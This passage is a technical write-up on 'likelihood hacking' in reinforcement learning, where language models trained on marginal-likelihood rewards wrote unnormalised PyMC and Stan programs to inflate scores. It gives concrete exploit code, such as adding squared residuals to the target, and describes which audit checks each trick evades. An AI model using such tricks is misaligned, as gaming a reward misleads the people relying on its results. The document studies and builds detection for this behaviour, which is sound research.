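A program that never observes the flips has the same total mass, because its likelihood has no terms and Z is therefore 1 for every sequence. Observing a made-up constant instead of the data has nearly the same effect. If the program hard-codes three heads as its observations and sets the coin's bias to 0.999, its reward is −0.003 nats whatever the real flips were.

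A program gains more by ignoring discrete data as the dataset grows. On three coin flips, the true model averages −1.94 nats, so a program that ignores the flips and scores 0 gains about 2 nats. On 100 flips, a fair-coin model scores −69 nats, so ignoring them gains 69. With continuous data, a program can place a density spike on each observed value when it runs, so its reward has no upper limit and its total mass is infinite.

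Milder versions resemble ordinary statistical practice. Suppose a program sets a coin's bias to the share of heads in three flips and then observes the same flips. Three heads get probability 1, and so do three tails. Each of the six mixed sequences gets (2/3)² × (1/3), or 4/27, so the probabilities of all eight sequences sum to 2 + 6 × 4/27, or 2.89, instead of 1. Many careful modellers centre or scale a prior using the data, which does little harm to most posteriors. Under a marginal-likelihood reward, however, the program gains by using the data before predicting them, and the gain grows with the number of quantities it sets this way.

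### Improper priors

An improper prior has infinite total mass. The usual example is a flat prior, which gives every real number the same density. Stan uses one by default for any unbounded parameter declared without a prior, and human-written Stan programs often rely on this. The posterior is usually fine, because the data determine where the parameter lies and the prior's constant density cancels in Bayes' rule.

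The height does not cancel in the marginal likelihood, and nothing determines what it should be. Take a Stan program for the coin with a flat prior on the log-odds:

```stan
parameters { real u; }
model { y ~ bernoulli_logit(u); }
```

For heads, heads, tails, Z is 1/2, six times the value under the uniform prior on the bias. For three heads, Z is infinite, because the likelihood stays close to 1 however large the log-odds become. Replacing `u` with `u / 1000` in the model block doesn't change the posterior for the coin's bias, but a given range of log-odds then corresponds to a range of `u` a thousand times wider. Z therefore rises by a factor of 1,000 on the mixed sequence, and the reward goes from −0.69 to +6.21 nats. The same rescaling works for each parameter with a flat prior.

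Flat priors also avoid the penalty for vagueness. In the earlier example with 20 measurements averaging 1.0, widening the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 1000 lowered the score by 6.41 nats. A flat prior of height 1 is even vaguer, but it scores 1.42 nats higher than the prior with standard deviation 1.

PyMC's SMC code draws its first particles from the prior by default, which it cannot do if the prior is flat over the whole real line. A program can avoid this problem by starting with a proper prior and adding a score term. Without its 10⁻⁶, the term −log θ − log(1−θ) turns a uniform prior on the bias into exactly the flat prior on the log-odds described above.

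### What the predictive form cancels

In the predictive reward, a constant appears in both log Z terms and cancels, as does the arbitrary height of a flat prior.

The same is true of any score term that depends only on the parameters. Such a term changes the prior from p(θ) to exp(s(θ)) p(θ). As long as Z for the training data is finite, the posterior is proper and the program's predictive probabilities for the new point sum to 1. If the altered prior leads to bad predictions, the program is penalised for them. The predictive form would therefore neutralise most of the coin catalogue, including the term named "regularisation".

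It doesn't neutralise terms that involve the new point. A program that ignores the data earns 0 nats in both forms. Added densities still gain 0.69 nats on the new point, and a bonus of 1 nat per data point still leaves 1 nat after the subtraction. The hacks that Karwowski and colleagues list from their Stan regression experiment, which used the predictive form, all involve the responses. If N(y; m, s) is the normal density with mean m and standard deviation s, one program gives each response the score

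log N(y; βx, 1) + β log N(y; βx, 0.5)

The first term is an ordinary observation of `y`. The second is another observation of `y`, multiplied by the slope β. A prediction error of r contributes −r²/2 to the first term and −2βr² to the second. When β is below −0.25, their sum is positive and the score increases with the size of the error. The program then gives the most density to the values of `y` that it predicts worst, and its total mass is infinite.

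### Breaking normalisation without gaining

Observing the coin flips twice breaks normalisation, but it lowers the reward. The likelihood of a sequence with k heads becomes θ²ᵏ(1−θ)⁶⁻²ᵏ, and its average under the uniform prior is (2k)! (6−2k)! / 7!. This gives 1/7 for three heads and 1/105 for a mixed sequence, so

M = 2 × 1/7 + 6 × 1/105 = 12/35

Observing the data twice lowers the program's reward by 0.56 nats on three heads and by 2.17 nats on a mixed sequence. This can't raise the reward on any discrete data, because squaring a probability can't increase it. GRPO would therefore discourage double observation in the coin task even without a special check.

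On continuous data the result depends on the scale. For a Gaussian with a fixed mean and standard deviation σ, the squared density integrates to

M = 1 / (2σ√π)

This exceeds 1 only if σ is below about 0.28, and changing the units can bring σ below that value. For example, lengths with a standard deviation of 25 centimetres give M = 0.011 when the data are in centimetres and M = 1.13 in metres.

A mass above 1 doesn't guarantee a gain, because squaring a Gaussian also makes it narrower. If the original Gaussian was the true distribution, the squared one is too narrow for the data even after dividing by M, which lowers the reward by 0.15 nats per point on average. Double observation therefore raises the expected reward only when log M exceeds this loss, which requires σ below 0.24.

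One program in Karwowski and colleagues' catalogue observed the flips twice, but the second observation didn't change the score because it used a Beta(1, 1) distribution, whose log density is zero at both 0 and 1. The high reward came from a separate score term like −10 log(p + 10⁻⁶). An auditor who stopped at the double observation would have found a real irregularity but missed the cause of the high reward.

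A program from a separate PyMC run, on regression with three covariates, shows how far the total mass and the reward can diverge. Slightly rewritten, it is:

```python
slopes = pm.Normal("slopes", mu=0, sigma=1, shape=3)
sigma = pm.HalfCauchy("sigma", beta=2.5)
line = pm.math.dot(data["X"], slopes)
pm.Normal("response", mu=line, sigma=sigma, observed=data["y"])
pm.Potential("residual_scale", pm.math.log(sigma) - 1)
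```

A comment in the original code describes the last line as an optional prior on the residual variance. The exponential of the term is σ/e, so M is the prior mean of σ divided by e. The half-Cauchy prior has such a heavy tail that its mean is infinite, so M is infinite too. But the change in reward depends on the posterior. If the posterior is concentrated near σ = 1, the term lowers the reward by about 1 nat. It raises the reward only when the posterior mean of σ exceeds e, or about 2.72.

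So training doesn't push M in any particular direction. It favours programs that score well on the data they receive, and some unnormalised programs score badly. An auditor therefore can't treat a low reward as evidence that a program is valid, or attribute a high reward to an M far from 1 without knowing which line produced it.

### What score terms are for

These languages permit this because most users want only the posterior, which doesn't change when the unnormalised density is multiplied by a constant. Karwowski and colleagues describe observing as a primitive inspired by Bayesian statistics, and scoring as a lower-level primitive inspired by Monte Carlo methods. A language that offers both makes it convenient to write unnormalised distributions for a sampler, but not every program in it corresponds to a Bayesian model.

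Suppose an expert believes a coin's bias is near one half, give or take 0.1. A statistician could add −(θ − 0.5)²/(2 × 0.1²) to the score of the uniform-prior program. The posterior is then the same as under a normal prior restricted to the range 0 to 1. But the term lacks its normalising constant, so the prior's total mass is 0.25 instead of 1, and a marginal-likelihood reward would score this sensible program 1.38 nats too low. Adding 1.38 to the score term corrects the error. A positive constant in a score term can therefore make a program valid, and we can't tell whether it does without working out the total mass of the rest of the program.

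Score terms also let programmers write likelihoods that the language doesn't provide. In a hidden Markov model, for example, an unseen state changes over time and influences each observation. Stan can't sample discrete unknowns, so the programmer sums over the possible states in code and adds the logarithm of the result to the score. Capture–recapture studies of animal populations and survival studies with incomplete records often need similar code. If the programmer does the sum correctly, M is still 1.

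Using the same data more than once can also be legitimate. Karwowski and colleagues mention hierarchical models in which one measurement belongs to several parts of the likelihood. Composite likelihoods replace an intractable joint distribution with a product over overlapping groups of data points, deliberately counting each point more than once. They can give good parameter estimates, but their total mass is generally not 1, so we shouldn't use them as a marginal-likelihood reward even when the author is trustworthy.

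Karwowski and colleagues list an equivalent interface in each of the common languages:

| Language | How a program adds to its own score |
|---|---|
| PyMC | `pm.Potential`, or a custom `logp` function |
| Stan | `target +=` |
| Pyro | `pyro.factor` |
| NumPyro | `numpyro.factor` |
| Turing.jl | `@addlogprob!` |
| WebPPL | `factor(score)` |
| Gen.jl | a custom distribution with its own `logpdf` |
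| BUGS and JAGS | the "zeros" or "ones" trick |

A custom density function can change the score as freely as a score term can, since its author chooses the number it returns. BUGS and JAGS, two older languages, lack a direct scoring command, so their users pretend to observe a zero from a Poisson distribution with rate λ, which adds −λ to the score. Because λ can't be negative, this trick can only lower the score. A program could still use it in place of the real data and report a value close to 0 nats. Observing a constant from a narrow Gaussian can raise the score, and it needs only features that every language in the table provides.

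## What happened when language models were trained on this reward

Karwowski and colleagues trained language models on marginal-likelihood rewards for coin flips in PyMC, a regression with three covariates in PyMC, and a regression with one covariate in Stan. In all three settings, the models wrote some programs that broke normalisation, and in the coin and Stan runs a few of these received far more reward than any honest program could. But programs that broke normalisation stayed rare, and the results don't show that training made them more common.

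### The coin runs

Karwowski and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight language model with four billion parameters. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small set of adjustments to them. Each training step used five prompts, each with its own three flips, and the model wrote 160 programs per prompt, or 800 in all. The researchers estimated each program's log marginal likelihood using SMC with 500 particles, then updated the model using GRPO without a KL penalty. They ran this twice with different random seeds.

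| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 29 | 28 |
| Programs written | 23,053 | 22,257 |
| Valid programs (those that ran) | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Valid programs with a positive reward | 64 (0.37%) | 42 (0.25%) |
| Valid programs with a score term | 804 (4.6%) | 606 (3.6%) |
| Programs at the 20-nat ceiling | 5 | 12 |
| Highest share of unnormalised programs in any check | 12.5% | 20% |

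The positive rewards are the most reliable result. No normalised model of coin flips can earn more than 0 nats, so none of the 106 programs that did was a normalised model. Every program that earned more than 3 nats contained a score term.

The number of positive rewards understates the problem, because a program can inflate its score and still have a negative reward. In the first run, at least 740 of the 804 programs with score terms had rewards of zero or less. Some of those terms may have been harmless, but others, like the one that added log 4, made the total mass wrong without producing an impossible reward.

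Summing the marginal likelihood over all eight sequences finds both kinds. Karwowski and colleagues report that this test flagged 11 of 961 programs sampled across six coin runs without safeguards, or 1.1%. If that rate held in the first run, about 200 of its valid programs were unnormalised, roughly three times the number with positive rewards.

They also ran the test during training, on five to ten programs every five steps. By step 5, it had flagged one program out of eight in each run. Unnormalised programs therefore appeared early, but eight programs are too few to estimate well how common they were. The 95% confidence interval for one in eight runs from 0.3% to 53%. If 1% of programs were unnormalised, a check of eight would find none 92% of the time. The 12.5% and 20% in the table are the highest results from several such checks, so we shouldn't read them as rates for the whole run.

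Programs with positive rewards also had little effect on the average reward. Even if all 64 in the first run had reached the ceiling, replacing each with an honest program that earned −2 nats would have lowered the average over all valid programs by only 0.08 nats. That is less than the 0.14 nats by which the uniform-prior model beats the fair coin on average.

For an individual program the gain was much larger. In a group with 120 working programs that average −2 nats, one more program at the ceiling has an advantage of almost 22 nats. The largest difference between the two honest coin models on any sequence is 0.69 nats. So GRPO would strongly reinforce these programs whenever they turned up, but they didn't turn up often. At least 81 of the 145 groups in the first run, and at least 98 of the 140 in the second, contained no program with a positive reward.

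### Did training make score terms more common?

The abstract in the conference proceedings says training raised violation rates "well above the untrained-model baseline". The latest version of the paper omits this claim from its abstract, and the evidence for it is weak.

Karwowski and colleagues list ten exploit patterns and the training step at which each appeared. Five appeared at steps 0 to 2 and the other five at steps 6 to 8. A program from step 0 earned 7.62 nats. That step was presumably the first batch, so the language model wrote the program before any reinforcement learning, and by step 2 it had received only two updates. Evidently the model could already write such programs without being trained on this reward.

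The share of programs with score terms probably reflects the prompt in part, because the prompt listed these terms among the constructs a program could use. A model that reads this will sometimes try `pm.Potential` whatever the reward is. The exploits are no less real, since an honest modeller could read the same prompt and add a correctly normalised term.

Then there is the baseline itself. Karwowski and colleagues sampled 200 programs from each of seven untrained language models and ran a heuristic classifier over them:

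| Model | Programs that compiled | Programs flagged, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 99.0% | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 100.0% | 1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 89.0% | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 97.5% | 3 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 89.0% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.5% | 2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 6.0% | 4 |

In total, the classifier labeled 11 of the 1,400 programs the models wrote as exploits, or 0.79%. This baseline isn't directly comparable to the 4.6% and 3.6% from the training runs, which include any use of a score term, harmless or not, as a share of only the programs that ran. As a share of everything written, the training figures are 3.5% and 2.7%.

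The exact test on the 961 sampled programs comes closer to measuring exploits. Its result of 1.1% is hardly distinguishable from 0.79%, because with samples of this size a difference that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, since one comes from a heuristic and the other from a calculation.

The seven models also don't include the one that was trained. The three Qwen3 models in the table had one flagged program among 600, while Mistral had four among 200, so the choice of baseline could change the apparent effect of training about tenfold. The right comparison is between the same model before and after training, with the same prompts and test. To detect a rise from 1% to 2% with 80% power, we would need about 2,300 working programs, or roughly four steps' worth, from each end of the run. Enumerating eight sequences for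 each program would take about 18,000 SMC runs per end. We could instead count positive rewards at each step, which needs no further inference because the training loop has already computed every reward. The totals in the table can't show a trend because they pool all the steps.

### Regression in PyMC

The same 4-billion-parameter model also learned to write PyMC regressions with three covariates. As an example of likelihood hacking from this run, Karwowski and colleagues give a program from step 11 that adds log σ − 1 to its score, where σ is the residual standard deviation.

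This program has infinite total mass, but the added term lowers the reward unless the residuals are large, so it is poor evidence that the reward encourages hacking. A single example, with no count of similar programs, shows that a language model can write an unnormalised regression while trying to be helpful, but not whether such programs become more common during training.

### Regression in Stan

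The Stan experiment used a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, and the predictive reward described earlier, with the slope `beta` as the only unknown. Karwowski and colleagues combined two task descriptions with eight system prompts and generated 16 programs for each combination, so they scored 256 programs at each of the 200 training steps.

The average reward was −2.86 nats. A program that knows the slope and the noise level earns −2.25 on average, and one that knows the slope but sets the noise to 1 instead of the true 2.3 earns −3.56. So the typical program was an ordinary regression with a mediocre guess at the noise. At epoch 88, however, one program earned 1,841.57 nats with this model block:

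```stan
model {
  vector[N] residual;
  residual = y - beta * X;
  target += sum(residual.^2);
}
```

An ordinary regression subtracts a multiple of each squared residual from the score, so that bad predictions make the data less probable. This program adds the squared residuals instead. For a new point with covariate x, a given slope β contributes the factor

exp((y − βx)²)

A perfect prediction gets a factor of 1, a miss of 3 units gets about 8,100, and a miss of 10 gets about 10⁴³. To find the total data mass, we integrate this factor over every possible value of y. The factor keeps growing as y moves away from the prediction in either direction, so the integral is infinite for every β. Averaging over β therefore gives an infinite M, whatever weights the training data give to the values of β.

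The reported reward was finite only because the quadrature over β stopped at fixed bounds. Within those bounds, the worst-fitting slopes, which lie at one end of the range, dominate the integral. If the range runs from −B to B, the reward is roughly the average of (y − βx)² over the test points, with β at that end. For large B, this is close to B² times the average of x². If the covariates are typically of size 1, a bound of about 43 would give a reward near 1,840, and doubling the bound would quadruple it.

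Squared residuals had already appeared at batches 10 and 28, written as a loop. A program at batch 66 got the same effect by multiplying the normal log density, which falls with the square of the error, by a large negative constant. A less obvious program, from batch 91, first observes y in the usual way, under a normal distribution centred on the regression line. It then computes the log of the probability that a second normal distribution, with the same centre and standard deviation 0.5, gives a value no larger than y, and adds `beta * X` times that log to the score. The log is never positive, so when `beta * X` is negative, the product is a bonus that grows as y falls further below the prediction. If `beta * X` is negative enough, the bonus outweighs the penalty from that observation and the total mass is again infinite.

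### A hint in the Stan prompt

One of the eight system prompts included the advice that "a compact high-score pattern" could use unnormalised log-density terms. Its example added two normal log densities for the responses, both centred on the regression line, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. This counts each response twice, so the example is a likelihood hack, with a mass of 0.36 for each new point. Karwowski and colleagues say they made sure that their examples contained no high-scoring hacks, and this one does score badly. When the noise has a standard deviation of 2.3, the example scores about −14.4 nats per point even if the slope is known. The second density contributes −10.8 of those nats because its standard deviation is far too small.

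At batch 120 the language model wrote the same two terms but multiplied the second by `beta`, producing the program described earlier, which can gain from bad predictions. We can't attribute this exploit to training alone, because the prompt already contained everything except that multiplication, along with a statement that the pattern scored well.

This example had less influence on the squared-residual program, which contains no density. But the prompt still showed the model that it could write to `target` directly, which is all the program requires. An experiment testing whether a model finds score terms unaided would have to leave them out of every prompt.

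### Found repeatedly but not learned

Karwowski and colleagues tracked the share of GRPO groups that contained at least one likelihood-hacking program. A straight line fitted to this share over training had a slope of 0.0678 (95% confidence interval −0.0024 to 0.1381). For the share of the reward that came from hacking programs, the slope was 0.0144 (−0.0075 to 0.0362). Both intervals include zero. The first result is borderline (p ≈ 0.06), and the second could easily be chance.

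The true uncertainty is probably wider. Neighbouring training steps come from nearly the same model, so a simple regression that treats them as independent gives intervals that are too narrow. The audit also examined only a small percentage of the outputs. This was the final run after around 15 full or partial attempts with various settings, so the result might not repeat under slightly different settings.

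Counting the groups that contain a hack makes hacking look more common than counting individual programs does. If each program has an independent 1% chance of being a hack, about 15% of groups of 16 will contain at least one. That share could also rise because the hacks were spread more evenly across groups, even if their number stayed the same.

Meanwhile, the programs became much less varied. By the end, only about 13 of 256 programs were distinct (around 5%), and these were correct programs with ordinary scores. The lack of variety slows GRPO down, because a group of identical programs has no differences in reward to learn from.

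Karwowski and colleagues say that they kept finding high-scoring hacks but couldn't get the model to internalise them through training. Consistent with this, squared residuals appeared at batch 10, but the average program at epoch 88 was still an ordinary regression.

The penalties may partly explain the loss of variety. The reward for a program that didn't compile rose steadily from −500 nats at the start of training to −265 halfway through and −30 at the end, while a ceiling limited any reward to 50 nats. Early in training, a model could therefore gain almost 500 nats by replacing a broken program with an ordinary one, but only about 53 by replacing an ordinary program with the best possible hack. Under such a reward, repeating code that reliably compiles is a good strategy, and trying unusual score terms is risky. Karwowski and colleagues don't test this explanation, and they say that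 their measurements can't show what caused the loss.

They mention several remedies they didn't have time to try. A replay buffer would store rare high-scoring programs and train on them again. A KL or entropy term in the objective would keep the outputs varied. GFlowNet training aims to make the model write programs in proportion to their reward instead of converging on the best one. However, each remedy might also help the language model retain its hacks, so a run that fixed the loss of variety would probably show more hacking than this one did.

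### Longer runs and other models

None of these experiments shows likelihood hacking taking over. The coin runs lasted fewer than 30 steps, and hacking might still take over in a longer run, because nothing in the reward discourages it and a successful hack in the coin task scores some 20 nats higher than an honest program. But we can't infer takeover from the reward alone, since the Stan run showed none in 200 steps, even though the possible gain was larger.

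Whether reward hacking emerges may also depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking there through reinforcement learning, and they suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalise hacking from one coding problem to another. When they trained models directly on examples of hacking, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models generalised much more readily.

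Every model that Karwowski and colleagues trained belongs to the Qwen family, and the coin runs used a Qwen 3 model, so their low rates of hacking might partly reflect the family. But the comparison is loose. The coin task repeats one problem with different flips, so a model doesn't need to generalise far to reuse an exploit. The Stan model also came from an earlier generation, Qwen 2.5, which EleutherAI's suspicion doesn't cover.

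Both trained models are small by current standards, and it isn't obvious what a stronger one would do. It would write fewer broken programs, and it might work out that adding a score term raises the reward without first finding one by chance. It might also know enough statistics to write the correct model from the start. In the coin task, score terms would then be the only way to raise the reward further. Karwowski and colleagues have released the code for their experiments, so others can repeat the coin runs with a stronger model, using one prompt that permits score terms and one that doesn't mention them.

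## Checking a program's reward from outside

Anyone who repeats the coin runs will have to find perhaps two hundred unnormalised programs among about 20,000, and reading them all isn't practical. Often we can instead run a program on data we choose and look at the numbers it returns. The check that takes the least work uses only the reward that the training loop has already computed. Those that take the most work use the data a program generates instead of its own score.

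### The ceiling at zero

A valid model of discrete data can't have a log Z above zero, so a positive reward must come from estimation error or from a model whose probabilities over all possible data sum to more than one. On coin flips, estimation error can't produce a positive reward, so only the second cause remains. A training loop can reject positive rewards without extra computation.

The ceiling follows from the definition of M. The terms in the sum can't be negative, so M is at least as large as the sum of any subset of them. If a program reports 0.7 for three heads and 0.7 for three tails, we know M is at least 1.4 without checking the other six sequences.

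Many unnormalised programs do not exceed the ceiling. The program that sets each flip's bias to the flip itself scores 0 nats with M = 8, and the program that added log 4 scored −0.51. Longer datasets allow larger gains, because a program that ignores 100 flips can gain dozens of nats without exceeding the ceiling.

On simulated tasks, but not on real data, we also know the highest average reward that a valid program can reach without seeing the data. It is −1.94 nats in the coin task and at most −2.25 per test point in the Stan regression. With eight test points, rewards in the regression have a standard deviation of about 0.25 around that average, so a reward of −1 is suspicious, but the run allowed rewards up to 50.

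### Summing over every dataset

For three flips, we can compute M directly by summing over all eight possible sequences, as Karwowski and colleagues did with a tolerance of 0.05 in log M. This check finds programs with too little mass as well as too much, whatever their reward on the observed flips.

The number of SMC runs doubles with every flip. Three flips need 8 runs, ten need 1,024, twenty need about a million and thirty need about a billion. For an ordinary coin model, we could run just one sequence for each possible number of heads, since the order doesn't matter. But we would then miss a program that adds 20 nats only when the flips alternate.

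Another shortcut is to split a program's score into its parts at a single posterior draw and see how much the score terms contribute. Karwowski and colleagues report that this missed two of their ten exploit patterns. One was the difference between the logarithms of two estimates described earlier. The other was a smooth function of two hidden parameters and earned 10.43 nats.

Enumeration also misses some ways of gaming the reward. A program that adds a bonus of 0.04 nats passes, although that is more than a quarter of the average difference between the two honest coin models. The program that hard-codes the observed flips passes because its mass is 1. The result holds only for the inputs we tried, so a program that adds no bonus on three flips may still add one on four.

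### Integrating over continuous data

With continuous data the sum becomes an integral. In the Stan experiment, Karwowski and colleagues kept it one-dimensional by adding one new point at a time. For each test covariate x of an audited program, they computed

M(x) = ∫ Z(training data and (x, y)) / Z(training data) dy

using one quadrature over the slope to get each Z and another over y.

Quadrature returns a finite number even when the integral is infinite. The check used a Gauss–Hermite rule for y, which evaluates the function at a few fixed points and works well if the function falls off like a bell curve. The squared-residual program multiplies its score for a new point by exp(y²) when the prediction is zero. The rule gives 13 for the integral of that factor with three points and 146 with five. The true integral is infinite, so neither number is a valid estimate, though the growth between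 them is a warning sign.

A subtler program might add a floor of 10⁻⁶ to a standard normal density. The result integrates to 1.00002 between −10 and 10, which would pass any reasonable tolerance, but its integral over the whole line is infinite. The floor raises the program's score on outliers. A measurement ten standard deviations from the prediction scores −13.8 nats with the floor and −50.9 without it.

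The evaluator also has to check the tails. Karwowski and colleagues flagged programs whose predictive density did not decay at large |y|, because the quadrature result can't be trusted for them. They report that such programs were very rare but give no count. Decay alone doesn't guarantee that the density has a finite integral. A power-law tail must fall faster than 1/|y|, so the log density should drop by more than 2.3 nats each time |y| grows tenfold. For a Cauchy distribution, which has heavy tails, it drops by 4.6 nats.

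Quadrature can miss extra narrow spikes, such as spikes at every integer when the data are rounded, because they can fall between its points. We can detect them by comparing the density at an observed value with the density a tiny distance away.

### What the subtraction leaves behind

The subtraction in the predictive reward cancels a constant score term, but not one that grows with the data. If the term is c(n) when the program receives n data points, the reward changes by c(n + 1) − c(n), and the Stan interface passes the number of data points to the program as `N`. With eight training points, the gains are:

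| Score term for n data points | Gain in predictive reward (nats) |
|---|---|
| 9.21 | 0 |
| log(n + 1) | 0.11 |
| n | 1 |
| n² | 17 |
| 50 if n = 9, otherwise 0 | 50 |

The last row is possible because the evaluator always compares eight points with nine. In every row, log M(x) equals the gain, so the one-dimensional integral would detect every term except the first, which does not harm a predictive reward.

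If the reward is the full log Z, the constant matters, and M(x) = 1 doesn't rule it out. We can detect it by running the program on an empty dataset. A valid program should return log Z = 0, because the prior integrates to 1 and there is nothing to observe. The program with the constant returns 9.21. If a score term depends only on the parameters, the result is log M. A single SMC run would therefore expose most of the coin catalogue. It wouldn't expose log(n + 1), which is zero when n is zero, or a program that treats an empty dataset as a special case. The test also can't be run through the Stan interface, which requires at least one data point.

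### Sampling datasets when there are too many

For larger spaces we can estimate M from a sample. Choose a reference distribution q that we can draw datasets from and evaluate. Then

M = Σ Z(y) = Σ q(y) · Z(y)/q(y)

so M is the average of Z(y)/q(y) over datasets drawn from q, provided that q can produce every dataset to which the program gives mass. Each Z can itself be an SMC estimate. If those estimates are unbiased, so is the estimate of M, and noisy SMC runs only add variance.

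Everything depends on how closely q resembles the program's distribution. If the program is valid, the variance of one ratio is

Σ Z(y)²/q(y) − 1

which is zero when q and Z match. Take 100 coin flips and let q be the uniform-prior coin. For a program that assumes a fair coin, the variance is 4.7, and 1,000 datasets give M to within about 7%. Now swap them, so that q is the fair coin and the program uses a uniform prior. The variance is about 2.5 × 10²⁶. The uniform-prior program gives 1/101 of its mass to 100 heads, a sequence that a fair coin practically never produces, and much of its remaining mass is on other lopsided sequences. The typical estimate would be far below 1, and nothing in the sample would show why.

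Continuous data behave the same way. Suppose a program treats the data as independent normal measurements with standard deviation 1, and q uses a standard deviation of 2. Each measurement multiplies the average squared ratio by 1.51. For 100 measurements the factor is around 10¹⁸, so we would need about that many datasets. If q's standard deviation is below 0.71, the variance is infinite even for one measurement. Bounding the ratio keeps the variance finite, and the convergence proof in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* assumes such a bound for its importance weights.

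A very high estimate is strong evidence against a program. The estimate is never negative and averages M, so a valid program produces an estimate above 100 at most 1% of the time. An estimate near 1 is less informative, because the sample could have missed the region with the excess mass.

### Comparing simulations with densities

A valid program describes the same distribution whether we run it forwards to generate data or use it to compute the density of given data. Score terms break this agreement because they change the density but have no effect on forward simulation.

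Statisticians have long looked for bugs in MCMC code by checking whether two ways of generating parameters θ and data y agree. John Geweke proposed such a test in 2004, and *Identification and Bayesian Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2024) describes its two simulators. The first draws θ from the prior and then y from the model. The second alternates between drawing θ given y with the MCMC sampler and drawing new data y given θ. If the sampler is correct, both produce the same joint distribution, so the difference between their averages of any chosen quantity, divided by its standard error, should look like a standard normal draw.

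For the program that observes three flips twice, with a uniform prior, the first simulator gives biases with mean 0.5 and variance 0.083. The second, using a posterior that counts each flip twice, also has mean 0.5, so comparing the means does not reveal the error. But its variance is 0.097 after one pass and rises until it settles at 0.104, because each pass starts from the distorted output of the last. *Testing MCMC code* (2014) refers to this effect when it says that the test amplifies subtle bugs. With 10,000 effectively independent draws from each simulator, the averages of θ² would differ by nearly five standard errors.

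Simulation-based calibration avoids the alternating chain. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) describes the procedure: draw θ from the prior, simulate data from that θ, sample the posterior given those data, and record the rank of the original θ among the posterior samples. Over many repetitions, every rank should be equally common. Double observation makes the posterior too narrow, so the original θ falls at the extreme ranks too often. Correlated posterior samples also distort the ranks, so an auditor has to thin the samples before ranking.

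A failed test doesn't prove that the program is at fault. *An MCMC hypothesis test to check a claimed sampler* (2025) tested a published sampler for the G-Wishart distribution and concluded that it draws from the wrong distribution. To rule out a coding error, its two authors implemented the sampler separately, one in Python and one in Matlab. The paper adds that the errors seem reasonably small, so the sampler may still be an acceptable approximation. A slightly inaccurate inference engine would make honest programs fail too if we ran the test for long enough. The test also doesn't show where the fault lies, as *Testing MCMC code* warns, and it can take a lot of computation. *A note on simulation methods for the Dirichlet-Laplace prior* (2025) used 250,000 iterations of each simulator to compare an original sampler with its correction.

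Both tests have a larger gap for our purpose, which is that they use only posterior samples. A constant in the score doesn't change the posterior, so a program with M = 10,001 passes. To detect constants, we need a comparison that uses the reported Z itself. Take any normalised distribution g over datasets, simulate datasets from the program and average g(y)/Z(y). If the reported Z matches the simulations, and the program can produce every dataset that g can, the average is

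Σ Z(y) · g(y)/Z(y) = Σ g(y) = 1

For the uniform-prior coin, let g be the fair coin. Half of the simulations give three heads or three tails, where g/Z is 0.5, and half give mixed sequences, where it is 1.5, so the average is 1. If the program adds 5 nats to log Z, the average falls to e⁻⁵, or 0.007. If it observes the flips twice, the average rises to 7. Unlike the importance estimate, this estimate works best when g is narrower than the program's distribution. It can also flag a valid program. The program with hard-coded flips is valid, but its average is 1/8 because it can produce only one sequence.

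Here is how the checks do on three of the altered coin programs:

| Check | Adds a constant 9.21 | Sets each bias to the flip itself | Observes the flips twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward above zero | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Empty dataset | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Sum over eight sequences | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Geweke's test or calibration | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Average of g(y)/Z(y) | Caught | Caught | Caught |

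Some programs can't be tested by simulation. One example in PyMC's documentation puts three fixed data values into a hand-written normal likelihood inside a `pm.Potential`. The program has no observed variable, so it has no data to simulate. The documentation says that an observed normal variable would give the same result, which is true of the posterior but not of log Z. The hand-written density leaves out the constant −0.92 for each measurement, so log Z is 2.76 nats too high, and a language model that copied this example would be likelihood hacking.

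### Ignoring the program's own density

If we don't trust the program's density, we can use only its simulations. The program becomes a function that takes parameters and returns artificial data, and the evaluator works out from its output how probable the real data are. Score terms then have no effect on the reward.

For three flips, the evaluator can estimate log Z by counting how many simulations match the observed data. In 2,000 simulations of the uniform-prior coin, about 500 give three heads, which determines log Z to within about 0.04 nats. Counting doesn't work for 100 flips because the observed sequence will almost certainly never appear. The evaluator then has to generalise from similar datasets, which introduces new errors.

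ModelSMC, the search algorithm in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, uses simulations from each program to estimate p(x|θ), the density of an observation given the parameters. It draws parameters from the prior, runs the program with them, and gives the resulting pairs to a density estimator. The default estimator is TabPFN, a pretrained network that takes the pairs as examples in its input and needs no further training. ModelSMC then averages the estimated density of each real observation over new draws from the prior, and multiplies these averages together.

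The fitted density is normalised whatever the program does, so M is 1, as long as the program can't read the scoring data while it simulates. (A program that can read them will print them back.) The KL identity then applies to the fitted density rather than to the program's own distribution. The score can therefore be too high if the estimator smooths a poor program's output into something closer to the truth, or too low if a good program's output is hard to fit. The paper lists this bias as a limitation. When the researchers cut the simulations per program from 5,000 to 200 in a search for models of neurons, the median score of the best program worsened by about 11 nats. Some of that may be chance, since they ran each variant only five times.

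The neuron experiment also reduced each voltage recording to seven summary statistics before estimating its density. A program that matches the seven statistics gets full credit, even if the rest of its voltage trace is wrong. A researcher might accept that when searching by hand, but in a training loop the choice of statistics becomes part of the language model's training objective.

Multiplying one marginal likelihood per observation also changes the model. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference*, points out that this is wrong when the observations share parameters. For three heads and a uniform prior, each flip on its own has probability 1/2, so the product is 1/8 instead of 1/4. Earlier flips no longer affect the probability of later ones, so the model assigns the same probabilities as a fair coin. The product is correct if each observation has its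 own parameters, as separate neurons might.

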